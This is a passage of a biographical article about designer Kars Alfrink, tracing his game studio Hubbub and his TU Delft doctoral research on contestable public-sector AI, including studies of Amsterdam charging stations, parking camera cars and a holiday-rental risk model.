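# Kars Alfrink's career, from interaction design to research on contestable AI

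## Interaction design, games and the decision to do a doctorate, to 2018

Kars Alfrink (born 1980) is a Dutch designer and a researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He studies how to design contestable AI, meaning AI systems that are open and responsive to dispute. Between finishing his degree in 2002 and starting his doctorate in 2018, he designed software and games, taught, and for about seven years ran a studio, Hubbub, whose games dealt with subjects ranging from tax collection to drone warfare.

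His trade is interaction design, which means working out what people can do with a digital product at each step and how the product responds. This bears fairly directly on disputes over AI. A law may entitle a driver to object to a fine that a computer issued, but somebody has to design the letter, web page and procedure for objecting, and the right is of little use if they do it badly.

The terms "public AI" and "contestability" recur in Alfrink's later work. In his dissertation, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he uses "public AI" for adaptive data analysis that supports or automates decisions in the public sector, whether the system learns from data or follows fixed rules. A system is contestable if it is open and responsive to dispute throughout its life. In an interview for TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, Alfrink explained why this matters using the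 example of a bank loan. If a bank explains why it rejected an application, the applicant understands the decision better but is still refused, so they need a way to appeal. Beyond appeals against single decisions, Alfrink wants the data, labels and performance measures to be open to dispute, since people choose these long before a system makes decisions about anyone.

### Training and freelance work

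Alfrink studied at the Utrecht School of the Arts (HKU) from 1998 to 2002. He took a bachelor's degree in interaction design and then a European Media Master of Arts in Gaming, which the University of Portsmouth validated. Some biographies, including his TU Delft staff profile, *C.P. (Kars) Alfrink*, and his own home page, describe the second degree as a master's in interaction design. The title page of his dissertation, which is the more formal record, lists the gaming degree.

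He began at several web agencies and went freelance around 2007, as he told Delta, the university's news outlet. A profile from those years, Mediamatic's *Kars Alfrink*, describes him as working between interaction design and game design, on social web applications, casual mobile games and multi-touch systems. He thought play was crucial to any meaningful user experience and looked for projects that would test this belief. He was also teaching at HKU, where he coached a group of graduate students developing social games for a mobile phone manufacturer.

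Around the same time, he started and co-curated the Dutch offshoot of This Happened, a series of events at which designers told the stories behind their interaction design projects. He returned to organising later in his career.

### Hubbub

The freelance work grew into Hubbub. Alfrink's biographies differ on whether he founded the studio or co-founded it. According to a later Mediamatic profile, also titled *Kars Alfrink*, he founded it in 2009, and he writes of "founding" it in his dissertation. On his home page, however, he writes that he "cofounded and codirected" it. He had a partner by 2015, when re:publica's *Alper Cugun*, a speaker profile from a Berlin conference, introduced Cugun as an engineer and partner at Hubbub, by then a Dutch and German studio. Cugun had a master's degree from TU Delft, had led a data visualisation agency and had helped to found the Open State Foundation,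 a Dutch open government organisation. Alfrink probably started the studio and Cugun became a partner later, but no biography of either man gives the date Cugun joined.

Alfrink told Delta that he ran his studio, Hubbub, for "about five years", but his dissertation gives the period as 2009 to 2016. The longer span fits the other evidence, since there is a Hubbub game from 2009 and the studio was still doing business in 2015.

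As a consultancy, Hubbub helped organisations use games and play, from strategy to prototypes. It was also a studio that made its own games and toys, often with other independent makers. These tended to be critical or experimental.

The early work took place outdoors. In *Change Your World*, a street game in Rotterdam in 2009, several movements competed for territory in the city centre. According to Games for Cities, the playing area measured 400 by 400 metres and held 16 checkpoints. Each movement had nine flags and could put up to three players in the field at a time. A player could carry only one flag and could not touch another movement's flags. The movement with the most flags at a checkpoint when the round ended won the right to campaign there, so players with maps and walkie-talkies had to agree quickly on which checkpoints to go to. The organisers wanted to be seen in the city and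 to let participants experience collaboration first-hand. Games for Cities says both aims succeeded but gives no measure of either.

*Pig Chase*, a game set in a pig barn, brought Alfrink more press than any other project, though it was unusual for a studio of street games. He presented it at a conference in Dublin in a ten-minute talk, *Designing Play for Pigs and Humans* (2012), where the Interaction Design Association (IxDA) introduced him as Hubbub's "Chief Agent". Hubbub shows the game on its home page, but Science Gallery Dublin's *Playing with Pigs* attributes it to HKU and Wageningen University. It names Alfrink, Hein Lagerweij, Irene van Peer and Marinka Copier as designers, alongside the Wageningen philosopher Clemens Driessen. *Humans can now play computer games with pigs* (2011), in the trade publication Pig Progress, also names the animal welfare scientist Marc Bracke.

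The project began with Driessen's research into the ethics of pig farming, according to the Star Tribune's *Video games* (2012). Bored pigs chew one another's tails, so European Union rules require farmers to give them something to do. One farmer asked Driessen whether pigs would enjoy video games like the ones her children played on their Nintendo Wii. Driessen took the question to HKU. Alfrink said the team then widened it to how people relate to pigs and how a game might change that, and they liked the twist of using humans to entertain the animals.

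The human player holds a tablet that shows live video from the barn. Touching the screen moves a ball of light along a wall of the pen. The designers found out early on that pigs follow lights, and the player uses the ball to try to hold a pig's interest. When a pig touches the ball with its snout, coloured sparks fly off, according to the project's own description in 3tres3's *Playing with pigs* (2012). The human and the pig then try to bring the ball to a target together, and if they succeed, the wall shows something like fireworks.

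Some of the coverage treated *Pig Chase* as a finished product. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, suggested it could help farmers meet the welfare rules, and Pig Progress announced in December 2011 that the team had produced a computer game. A month later, however, Alfrink told the Star Tribune that the team was still building a playable prototype on a modest budget and had a long way to go before farmers could install the system in their barns. Only the designers and some students had played it. He thought the pigs seemed to enjoy it, but Scientific American noted that nobody had yet tested whether it entertained or mentally stimulated them. An academic article on the project, *What could playing with pigs do to us?* (2014), describes the responses of both species as "ambivalent". When Science Gallery Dublin exhibited the game, it showed a video of the first prototype and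 wrote of "numerous challenges ahead". There is no record of a farm adopting it.

Driessen cared less about adoption than about letting people explore the ethics of farming for themselves, outside the abstract language of moral philosophy and in a way that gave the pigs an active part. There is limited evidence that the game did this. Alfrink said that working on it had changed how the team thought about pigs. The prototype existed mainly to make people think and argue, much like those Alfrink would later build as a researcher.

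Hubbub made *Code 4* with HKU and a firm named Demovides for the Dutch Tax Administration, which wanted to know whether games could help to change its organisation, culture and behaviour. The studio described the game in Control's *Serious Games Special 2012* (2012), an issue of a Dutch games trade magazine. It is set in a grim near future in which a liquidity crisis has stalled the economy. A special group within the Tax Administration recruits the players to collect taxes in goods and distribute them to public organisations in need. Staff took part voluntarily, in teams that cut across the hierarchy. They played through a custom web application and live encounters with role-players, and the client could run the game again without Hubbub's help.

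Hubbub surveyed players before and after the game and reported that 80% of them had "an actual learning experience", and that a large number carried the lesson over into cultural change at work. The studio was evaluating its own product, and its account does not include the survey questions, the number of players or a comparison group. The same issue of Control reports randomised trials of games for patients with diabetes, cancer and depression, so stricter methods were already known in the field. The survey is therefore weak evidence that *Code 4* changed the organisation. The project is still good evidence that Alfrink had worked inside a large public body years before he studied one.

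*Bycatch*, a card game about drone strikes, is the Hubbub game closest to Alfrink's later subject. It is named after the animals that fishermen catch by accident. Boing Boing's *The drone warfare game where you spy on players with your smartphone* (2015) credits it to Subalekha Udayasankar and Hubbub, while board game reviewer Tom Vasel's *Bycatch Review* lists Udayasankar, Cugun and Alfrink as its designers and 2014 as its year. Three to five players each hold cards representing their nation's citizens. They try to find and kill the suspects among other nations' citizens while sheltering their own. To search, a player holds a smartphone in front of an opponent's hand and takes a single photograph. The opponent may hold the cards close and leave only a small gap, so the picture is often blurred or badly angled.

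The player then decides whether to strike anyway. Under the rules that ZNetwork quotes, the attacker discards two identical citizens, removes three consecutive cards from the opponent's hand and shows them to the table. The attacker gains 100 points for each suspect and loses ten for each dead civilian. A strike that hits one suspect and two civilians scores 80 points, and one that hits three civilians loses 30. Leaving aside the value of the two discarded cards, a player comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of hitting a suspect is above 30/110, or about 27%, so the rules reward striking on poor evidence.

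Reviewers disagreed about what this does to players. Boing Boing's reviewer found that killing innocents came to seem necessary, then almost easy, and then perhaps disturbing because it was so easy. Kill Screen's *A card game about drone strikes makes you comfortably numb* agreed that the game gets people talking, but its reviewer found the unease easy to bury during play. ZNetwork's reviewer condemned the game for turning a drone "murder spree" into entertainment. *Bycatch* models a decision that one party makes about other people using bad data, and the people on the cards cannot reply.

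### Singapore and the return to university

Hubbub closed for no obvious commercial reason. In a new-year post headed "Engaging sleep mode", the studio reported that business had been good in 2015 and that it had done much more consulting than the year before. Alfrink told Delta that he and his partner closed the studio because "we had done what we set out to do." Its home page now describes the studio as being in "hibernation".

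At about the same time, he went to Singapore and worked with start-ups there. One was building a system to recommend art, and through that work he first saw up close how machine learning changes a designer's job. He told TU Delft that designers already had tools for making realistic prototypes of ordinary software and had learned to talk to software engineers, but had no such habits for working with data scientists or with a technology whose output is probabilistic. It is hard to draw a product's screens in advance when nobody can say exactly what they will show. He concluded that a responsible designer needs a firm grasp of the technology, and that this was a question of ethics and politics as well as craft.

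Alfrink dates his decision to do a doctorate to 16 January 2016, when he sat outside a coffee shop on Singapore's Orchard Road and made notes about what to do next. He wanted to dig deeper into the impact of AI on design, and by a process of elimination he arrived at a doctorate in Delft. The topic at that stage was still machine learning and design in general. Dispute became part of the topic later, when Gerd Kortuem, who would become one of his supervisors, proposed "contestability" as a word for what interested him. In *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, an opinion piece for the university, Alfrink (2023) wrote that he had always been interested in how technology shapes urban space, and his street games reflect that interest.

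Alfrink's politics became more organised when he co-founded and coordinated Tech Solidarity NL, a grassroots community of Dutch technology workers who wanted to make the design and development of technology more just and egalitarian. He gives no founding year, but in his dissertation he lists it after Hubbub among the highlights of the roughly fifteen years before his doctorate. The group's achievements are undocumented. Its premise was that people who build technology should act together, an idea he returned to when he later argued that designers should organise collectively.

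He started at Delft in September 2018, more than two and a half years after the morning on Orchard Road. The pace was slower than in a start-up and the pay was much lower. He told Delta that he had felt comfortable from the first day. When he taught, he could add practical examples to the theory. He found it hardest to tell when his work was good, because the criteria he had used as a designer in industry no longer applied. He called doing research as a designer "an interesting puzzle" and thought he could solve it only by doing such research.

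## The doctorate at TU Delft and the first Amsterdam study, 2018 to 2022

Alfrink did his doctorate at TU Delft's Faculty of Industrial Design Engineering. Ianus Keller brought him into the university, and P.J. Stappers, a professor there, introduced him to Gerd Kortuem. Kortuem took what Alfrink called an "initial gamble" on him. Kortuem and Neelke Doorn became his promotors and Keller his copromotor, the Dutch titles for the supervisors who approve a dissertation.

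The three came from different departments. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) lists Kortuem in Sustainable Design Engineering, along with Alfrink, and Keller in Human Centered Design. Doorn, who has Dutch academic titles in both law and engineering, worked in Values, Technology and Innovation, a department of another faculty. Keller supervised Alfrink day to day and kept him close to his roots as a designer. Kortuem pressed him for novelty and relevance, and Doorn taught him a good deal about constructing arguments.

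### Funding and the Amsterdam partners

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) supported the research with grant CISC.CC.018. The grant was very probably for BRIDE ("Bridging data in the built environment"), a project that brought together philosophers, designers and computer scientists, though Alfrink does not name the project. According to the University of Twente's *Project Bride*, NWO funded BRIDE from 2018 to 2023 with €476,000 from a programme named Creative Cities – Smart Culture, and the letters in the grant number look like an abbreviation of that name. Alfrink also thanks his Twente colleagues on BRIDE in his dissertation, and he spoke at the project's closing event.

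BRIDE was about a 3D-printed bridge in Amsterdam. According to the AMS Institute, the robotics manufacturer MX3D was to build the bridge with sensors that would let citizens interact with it. The researchers wanted to learn how smart infrastructure changes a public space and how people might come to feel that the space is theirs. Alfrink worked on this early on, co-running a workshop called "Seeing Like a Bridge" at the ThingsCon conference in Rotterdam in December 2018. However, none of the three cases in his dissertation is about the bridge.

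He found those cases through other partners. The Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Metropolitan Solutions (AMS Institute) runs research projects in the city, including the Responsible Sensing Lab, which it says looks for ways to build social values into sensing systems in public space. Alfrink credits Thijs Turel, his contact there, with bringing him into projects, finding funding and introducing him to people. The municipality of Amsterdam operates the public charging stations that became his first case. ElaadNL, a knowledge institute for electric-car charging, and The Incredible Machine, a design studio, were already working on them.

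Alfrink joined the charging project after others had started it. The idea dates from 2016, two years before he began his doctorate, and according to TU Delft, the AMS Institute led the team. He and Kortuem agreed to advise on the design and lead its evaluation while pursuing their own research questions. He and his supervisors started the later work themselves, including the framework for contestable AI and the studies of camera cars and a risk model for holiday rentals.

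### A charging station that explains itself

Many drivers plug in their electric cars during peak hours, when local power grids may not be able to charge them all at full speed. Network companies therefore vary the charging speed, which they call smart charging. Research that Alfrink and his co-authors cite suggests that a grid could serve over 60% more electric cars this way without physical upgrades.

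Amsterdam's version, Flexpower, raises the charging speed when solar energy is available and lowers it around peak times. In July 2021 the city had 2,503 charging stations, and at the time of the study 452 stations, with two charging points each, belonged to Flexpower. Flexpower makes charging less predictable for drivers. A car may take longer than its owner expects, and the owner cannot tell why.

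The grid operator Alliander and ElaadNL worried about how the public would receive such systems, and in 2016 they commissioned The Incredible Machine to make smart charging visible. The studio produced the Transparent Charging Station, a piece of speculative design: a plausible future product designed so that people can discuss whether they want it. Its display, inspired by video games, showed how the software divided the electricity. Under its priority rules, shared cars, for example, would charge sooner and faster than private ones. The station attracted considerable public interest but raised doubts about whether this kind of transparency would be of any use on the street.

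ElaadNL and the studio started a follow-up, UI for Smart EV Charging, in 2019 with the municipality and the AMS Institute. This time they wanted a screen that would work with existing Flexpower stations. The prototype was a full-size cardboard copy of an Amsterdam charging station with a tablet on top. The screen listed the rules governing the charging speed, the current state of each rule and, once charging had begun, its effect on the speed. At the end of a session it showed something like a shop receipt, with the amount charged, any changes to the rules while the driver was away, and a code for downloading a copy. The prototype was not connected to a real charger. A researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control as the driver went through the steps.

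The study was constructive design research, in which making something, here a prototype, is a means of producing knowledge. Alfrink and his co-authors wanted to compare what transparency meant to the "experts" who designed and governed the system with what it meant to drivers. For the experts, they analysed project documents, such as the funding proposal and presentation slides, and Alfrink attended the design team's meetings and kept a field journal. For the drivers, they set up the prototype at a fast-charging facility in the centre of the Netherlands and recruited people who had come to charge their cars. Nine drivers took part over two days, five on the first and four on the second, and seven of the nine were men. Each tried to charge a car with the prototype while thinking aloud, and then gave an interview. (The design studio had separately interviewed five drivers about their needs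 before it designed the screen.)

This comparison uses two different kinds of evidence: a funding proposal, written to persuade, and drivers' immediate reactions to something they had just seen. Alfrink also belonged to the team whose documents he was analysing, which gave him access an outsider would not have had but made him less independent. He did not claim otherwise. His method, reflexive thematic analysis, involves labelling passages of text and grouping them into themes, and it treats the researcher's judgement as a tool rather than a source of error.

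### What the experts wanted and what the drivers said

The experts thought of transparency as truthful information about decisions otherwise inside a "black box". They believed this information would let drivers judge whether the system had treated them fairly. Their motive was largely practical, since they feared that people would reject smart charging if they could not see how it worked. They also wanted the design to convey a positive message about the city, with "no algorithmic doom scenarios". Nobody in the project questioned whether to use such a system.

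Most of the drivers did not mind the automation. Some trusted the technicians who built it, and one did not think she should have a choice when collective interests were at stake. Street charging matters little to people who can also charge at home or at work, and one driver said that on a short errand she did not care how fast her car charged.

The drivers did object to the policy of giving shared cars priority. None of the nine drove a shared car. Several accepted that the rule was good for sustainability but still disliked it, and an Amsterdam resident worried that the city's left-leaning politicians would take it further. By making the policy visible, the screen seems in some cases to have reduced their trust, roughly the opposite of what the experts had hoped for.

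The explanations also hindered drivers. Most began the session in the wrong order even though the instructions were on the opening screen, and several found the amount of information overwhelming. The first version gave the charging speed in amperes, which meant little to drivers, who wanted to know how full the battery was and how much longer charging would take. A few planned to use the information to charge at sunnier or cheaper times, but most, when pressed, did not expect to change their habits.

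Many drivers mistook the list of rules for a menu. They tapped on the rules or asked what they were supposed to choose, and some were annoyed that they couldn't change anything. One asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" Most would look for another charging point if they disagreed with the system, and one said he would complain on Twitter. No one spontaneously mentioned using the receipt to challenge a session, although TU Delft describes filing a complaint as one of the prototype's functions.

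Nine people at one site cannot show how common these reactions are, and most of them were well educated. They were also at a fast charger, imagining a slower one on a city street. Alfrink and his co-authors acknowledge that the group was narrow and that it excluded people without electric cars, who may lose parking space to the charging stations. The evidence that the menu confused people is still fairly convincing, because the researchers saw the confusion themselves and did not have to rely on people's predictions of their own behavior.

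### From transparency to contestability

Alfrink concluded from the study that people find transparency irrelevant and burdensome if they have no means of control. He and his co-authors built on this using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to an unsatisfactory organisation, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up to change it). A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a public system carries out policy, so the people it affects are also citizens with a right to a say in that policy. An explanation that only helps them decide whether to use a different charging point serves them only as consumers. They also need a way to dispute the rules with the officials who set them, and those officials need a way to respond.

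He used the word "contestable" early in the project. His dissertation lists a workshop paper with Turel and Kortuem, *Contestable City Algorithms*, from November 2019, the year the charging project began. The study therefore gave him a reason to pursue contestability more than it gave him the idea. In March 2021, when a documentary about the Transparent Charging Station premiered online, he contributed a statement titled "No Transparency Without Contestability".

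The study supports the negative half of his argument better than the positive half. Drivers who had explanations but no control saw little point in the explanations. But the control they had in mind was mostly a button to make charging faster or cheaper, and hardly any of them wanted to argue with the city. Alfrink and his co-authors suggest that people may not have cared enough about the organisation to object, or may have seen no way to do so. The study could not determine which explanation was right because the prototype gave drivers no real way to object.

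Charging is also a mild case. In his dissertation, Alfrink applies a test from the philosophers Rubel and colleagues, who hold that a system respects people's autonomy only if those people could reasonably endorse it. Whether they could depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake and how it spreads the burdens. It counts against Flexpower that drivers are not responsible for the weather or the state of the grid. But it is reliable, the stakes are low, and it models grid capacity for the city as a whole, so it does not disadvantage particular neighbourhoods. Most people could probably accept it. A system that helps decide whom inspectors visit would be less likely to pass the test.

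Scholars whom Alfrink cites disagree about how much transparency a person needs to contest a decision. Walmsley argues that people can challenge an outcome without knowing exactly how the system reached it, which makes contestability attractive where a model is too complex to explain. Sarra replies, in effect, that contesting means giving arguments, and that arguments require information about how and why the decision was made. Alfrink's position is closer to Sarra's. He regards transparency as essential to contestability, but thinks transparency is insufficient without contestability.

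### The framework of 2022

If public AI needs to be contestable, designers have to know what to build. Many principles for responsible AI existed by then, but they gave designers little practical help. Jobin and colleagues had counted eleven recurring principles, including transparency and fairness, and found that organisations agreed on the names but not on what they meant or how to apply them. Alfrink and colleagues set out to produce something more concrete for one principle, contestability. By March 2022, Alfrink was presenting the result at a seminar, where he argued that contestability cuts across the usual principles, according to TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022).

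Alfrink acknowledges that little of the material was new. He credits his initial inspiration to Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2017 were among the first to discuss contestability in the design of AI systems. They had studied a tool that automatically assessed psychotherapists' counselling sessions, and the counsellors wanted to be able to dispute its reports. Vaccaro and colleagues had described contestability as a property of the whole system that gives people a voice, and so makes decisions seem fairer. Almada had argued for "contestability by design", meaning that people should be able to intervene while a system is being developed as well as after it has made a decision. Alfrink and his supervisors contributed by systematically collecting such proposals in a form that designers might use.

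They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned design, AI and some word for dispute. The search found 1,600 records, and checking which papers the relevant ones cited, and which cited them, added 1,128. After removing duplicates, they had 2,707 records, of which they read 126 in full and kept 19. Their search terms included "contest", "disagree" and "dispute" but not "appeal", "recourse" or "redress", so they may have missed work from fields that use those words, although checking citations would have recovered some of it.

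They extracted five features of a contestable system from the 19 papers. A decision subject is a person affected by a decision that an AI system makes or supports, such as a driver. A human controller is a person who operates the system and can correct or override it, such as a civil servant. The table shows how many papers Alfrink lists for each feature in his dissertation. The charging examples are hypothetical.

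| Feature | Who creates or uses it | What it might be at a charging station | Papers (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them to constrain the system | A minimum speed that the software must always provide | 2 |
| Interactive controls | Human controllers, and sometimes decision subjects | A button for a driver in a hurry | 5 |
| Explanations | Mainly decision subjects | A screen that shows which rule slowed the car, and why the city adopted it | 13 |
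| Intervention requests | Decision subjects, and third parties on their behalf | A request for a person to review a session | 14 |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties | Public records of charging speeds in each neighbourhood | 9 |

The counts show how often scholars recommended a measure, not how well it works. Explanations and human review were the most common proposals. Only two papers proposed safeguards built into the system itself, but 11 recommended precautions at the planning stage, which the framework lists as practices rather than features.

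Several of the features require more than their names suggest. An explanation should cover how the system reached a decision and also justify it by giving reasons why the decision is good. Human review is a formality unless the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and access to more information than the system supplied. Human reviewers can be biased too, so Alfrink and colleagues suggest comparing the reviewers' results with those of the automated procedure. They also recognise that appeals put the burden on the person already harmed, and their remedies include letting third parties represent people and letting groups appeal together. A built-in safeguard could be a second, independent system that checks the first and passes any disagreement to a person.

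The framework's other half consists of six practices, mostly for developers, which cover a system's life from the first plan to daily use:

- Ex-ante safeguards come at the planning stage. Developers try to foresee harm and make contestability a condition for accepting the system.
- Agonistic approaches to development apply when developers are designing the system and obtaining its data. People whom the system will affect, or their representatives, argue with the developers over how the data and the model should represent them.
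- Quality assurance during development includes testing for bias and leaving enough time and money to act on what people say before the launch.
- Quality assurance after deployment means watching for unfair results and misuse, and treating corrections and appeals as information about what to improve.
- Risk mitigation continues throughout, mainly by teaching people what the system can and cannot do.
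- Third-party oversight also continues throughout. Outside bodies inspect the system, if necessary in a secure environment where the owner can disclose confidential data.

"Agonistic" refers to agonistic pluralism, a theory of democracy that treats conflict between legitimate opponents as permanent and useful. Alfrink and colleagues therefore expect disputes over a system. They want people to agree on a procedure for handling those disputes, and do not ask everyone to agree on the system before it goes into use. They recognise that careless developers could release a bad system and leave the public to find the faults, so they say developers must also account for the decisions that led to a dispute, which requires keeping records from the start.

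Alfrink (2022) also put the framework on a poster, again titled *Contestable AI by Design*, with one diagram of the features and one of the practices. The team derived the framework from the 19 papers. The drivers' responses were not part of that material, although TU Delft's account presents the charging study as a foundation for the framework.

Alfrink and colleagues called the framework provisional. Many of the 19 papers proposed untested measures, and the team had not yet tried the framework with the designers and civil servants who would have to use it. They also gave no instructions for applying it to a particular system. They expected it to suit local government but probably not autonomous weapons, where the stakes are extreme, or self-driving cars, where a person may have to intervene at once.

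## Testing contestability with civil servants and designers, 2022 to 2024

Alfrink next took the framework to people who build and run public AI, starting with the camera cars that Amsterdam uses to enforce paid parking. In January 2021, 13 Dutch municipalities had such cars. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, describe how Amsterdam's system arrives at a fine:

1. An officer drives through the streets while software reads the number plates of parked cars and looks them up in a national parking register.
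2. If the register shows no permit or payment, the driver has five minutes from the scan to pay.
3. An inspector employed by the company that operates the system looks at four photographs. The inspector checks that the software has read the plate correctly and that the driver was not, say, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In case of doubt, a colleague goes to look by scooter.
4. The municipal tax office looks up the car's owner and sends the fine.
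5. The owner has six weeks to object on a website that displays the photographs, with bystanders made unrecognisable.

The software can misread a plate, and the inspector can miss a good reason for stopping. In his dissertation, Alfrink points out that these errors more heavily affect people who often stop at the kerb, such as couriers and parents dropping off children. The fines are significant and rise if the owner pays late.

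According to Alfrink, Amsterdam realised only after it had started using the cars that some drivers deserved an exemption, and then it added the human review. It also added the website later. In his opinion article of August 2023, Alfrink gave the city's vocal residents part of the credit for what it had learned. He argued that governments should choose technology they can reverse and adapt, because nobody can foresee every consequence. He also gave an example of camera cars being put to a new use. During the pandemic, the Rotterdam police used them to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart, and in December 2022 the police were reprimanded for breaking privacy law.

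### A film about rubbish

Alfrink made a speculative design film with Simon Scheiber of Trim Tab Pictures to show civil servants what a contestable camera car might be like. The film lasts just under two minutes, and the AMS Institute paid for part of it. Parking was the city's main use for the cars, but the film is about rubbish. A camera car detects rubbish in the street, and software uses the images to decide where to send the collection trucks. Amsterdam had a real pilot of this kind. Alfrink and his co-authors chose rubbish because it is banal but still matters to people.

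Three things go wrong in the film. People feel watched and avoid public spaces. The software mistakes somebody's belongings for rubbish. Later, the model's training data goes out of date, so the trucks go to the wrong places and rubbish piles up. The residents respond in four steps: they read an explanation, contact the city through a channel built into the system, discuss the problem with an official, and agree with the city on what to do.

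Amsterdam's parking procedure already has something like the first two steps, since the owner can view the photographs and object on the same website. The film adds a conversation and a change to the system. A successful parking objection cancels one fine. In the film, complaints lead the city to print the car's purpose on its side, discard personal data before transmission and retrain the model regularly. The city in the film also has a person check the images before a truck sets out, much as the parking inspector already does.

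Seven Delft colleagues graded a rough cut of the film in February 2022, and Alfrink revised it before showing it to anyone in city government. The film makes contestability look easier than it probably is, because every complaint leads to an improvement and nobody complains in bad faith or waits months for an answer.

### Seventeen civil servants

Between May and September 2022, Alfrink and colleagues showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each by video call, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. Ten worked in urban innovation and research, three in digital strategy and information, two in legal affairs, and two in traffic, public space and parking. The team picked the first five participants and asked them to suggest others. It drew three themes from the transcripts, which cover 13 challenges.

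| Theme | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Enabling civic participation | Citizens' capacities; communication channels; feedback to developers; unequal reporting; limits of participation |
| Ensuring democratic embedding | Democratic control; external oversight; dispute resolution |
| Building capacity for responsibility | Organisational limits; accountability infrastructure; civil servants' capacities; commissioning; limited time and money |

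Unequal reporting is the most awkward of these for Alfrink's argument. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than people in poorer areas, and so get better service than the city considers fair. The rubbish-detecting cars were partly an attempt to correct this, because a camera records rubbish whether or not anyone complains. If the city adjusts the system in response to complaints, it may again favour the people who complain most. One interviewee said that the contestability in the film "assumes a very assertive citizen" and an official with the time and the will to listen.

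Several interviewees thought that the decision to use AI at all should be a political one. Voters can hold the politicians who commission a system to account, but those politicians often know too little to debate it, and the developers who understand it are unelected. After an election, a new city government changes its policies, but nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old ones. People who object to a decision can file a complaint, then go to an internal committee, the ombudsperson and finally a judge. Interviewees described these procedures as costly, stressful, still heavily dependent on paper mail, and likely to make people feel like offenders.

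The city's own organisation is a further obstacle. Moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, and the city may have to wait for the next tender before it can demand changes such as more transparency. The software that developers use to track faults accepts reports from human controllers but not from citizens. One interviewee warned that the staff who handle freedom of information requests were already two years behind.

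The interviews are good evidence about obstacles inside city hall, since the interviewees knew the contracts and procedures firsthand, but they cannot show how common the obstacles are elsewhere or what residents want. Alfrink and his co-authors acknowledge that they spoke only to civil servants, that more than half of these worked in innovation and dealt mostly with pilots, and that the answers were first impressions of a film. The interviews were also one-to-one, so nobody had to defend a view against a colleague who disagreed.

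### The Five Loops Model

Alfrink and his co-authors combined the interviewees' accounts into a diagram called the Five Loops Model. It is based on ordinary representative democracy: citizens elect politicians, politicians make policy, and developers turn that policy into software that helps make decisions about citizens. Five further loops feed disagreement back into this process.

1. Citizens appeal against individual decisions, as when a courier objects to a fine.
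2. Citizens take part in developing the system, for instance by testing the objection website before its launch.
3. Citizens take part in making the policy, such as the rules on who may stop to unload.
4. The city monitors appeals for faults in the software. Twenty objections from one street might reveal a sign that the cameras mistake for a number plate.
5. The city monitors appeals for faults in the policy. If most objections come from parents outside schools, the rule may need to change.

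Amsterdam put most of its effort into the first two loops, as did most research on contestability. Alfrink and his co-authors suggest that a fully contestable system needs all five and that the monitoring loops deserve particular attention. Those loops could also help a little with unequal reporting, because an official who looks at all the appeals together can check which neighbourhoods are missing. The model shows where citizens could intervene, but the study did not test whether adding a loop improves decisions.

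The paper received a Best Paper Award at CHI 2023, the main conference on human-computer interaction, according to TU Delft's *IDE researchers receive Best Paper Awards at CHI 2023*.

### The Agonistic Arena

Alfrink had meanwhile noticed that designers who used the framework produced work that, as he puts it in his dissertation, "did not feel quite right". They set out to make a system contestable but ended up making it transparent instead. He concluded that detailed instructions were not enough and that designers also needed a guiding idea.

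He took it from agonistic pluralism, the theory of democracy behind the framework's "agonistic" practices. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe developed the theory in opposition to deliberative democracy, whose proponents hope that people who reason together will reach a consensus. Mouffe holds that a consensus usually hides somebody's exclusion. She argues that democracy should therefore turn enemies into adversaries, who fight for their side but accept their opponents' right to do the same. On this view, a settlement is always provisional, and people must be able to reopen it.

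In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) turned the theory into a generative metaphor, a comparison that reframes a problem and so suggests different solutions. The term comes from Donald Schön, who thought disputes over social policy have more to do with how people frame problems than with how they solve them. The metaphor, the Agonistic Arena, presents a public AI system as a place where people contend with one another. An explanation is the remedy if the trouble with AI is that nobody can see inside it. But if the trouble is that the people it affects have nowhere to fight their case, they need a place to do so, and operators who lose need to be able to change the system.

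The team put the metaphor and the practical guidance into an infographic, "Contestability Loops for Public AI". The information designer Leon de Korte drew it in a clear-line comic style like Hergé's, on a large sheet that can be kept beside a desk. It follows an imaginary decision from the data to a fine and shows where people can intervene: before the decision, after it, through public information about the system, and through monitoring of past disputes. Another panel covers elections, policy and development. The framework's built-in safeguards have no panel of their own.

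### A model for finding illegal holiday rentals

In 2023, Alfrink tried out the infographic in five workshops at Dutch design agencies, after a pilot with 19 master's students. Eighteen professional designers with one to 35 years of experience took part, in groups of three to five. In each three-hour workshop, Alfrink explained contestable AI, the Arena and the infographic, then asked the designers to make a real Amsterdam system more contestable. They sketched for 33 to 55 minutes and produced ten concept designs in all.

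The system was a risk model for illegal holiday rentals. Residents of Amsterdam could let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and had to notify the city. When somebody reported a suspicious address, the model used the previous five years of cases to estimate the probability of an illegal rental there. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The data covered the residents (including date of birth, gender and family composition), the building (including type, floor area and number of rooms) and earlier housing cases.

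A civil servant received the score, with a chart showing how much each piece of data had contributed to it, and decided whether to investigate. If so, officers visited the home, and an enforcement lawyer decided whether there had been a violation. Fines ranged from €8,700 to €21,750.

This system is much harder for people to reasonably endorse than smart charging. The stakes are high, and people are not responsible for their gender or date of birth. A resident might also not know that a neighbour had reported them and a model had scored the report, so the inspectors' visit could be unexpected. The designers' briefing said a privacy assessment had kept sensitive information out, but the briefing also listed gender and family composition among the data.

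The city announced the pilot in early 2020 but never fully carried it out, first because of the pandemic and then because new legislation required hosts to have a permit and a registration number. This made it more practical to find offenders by collecting listings from rental websites than to wait for reports. The designers were improving a system that had never gone into regular use.

### Ten designs and three metaphors

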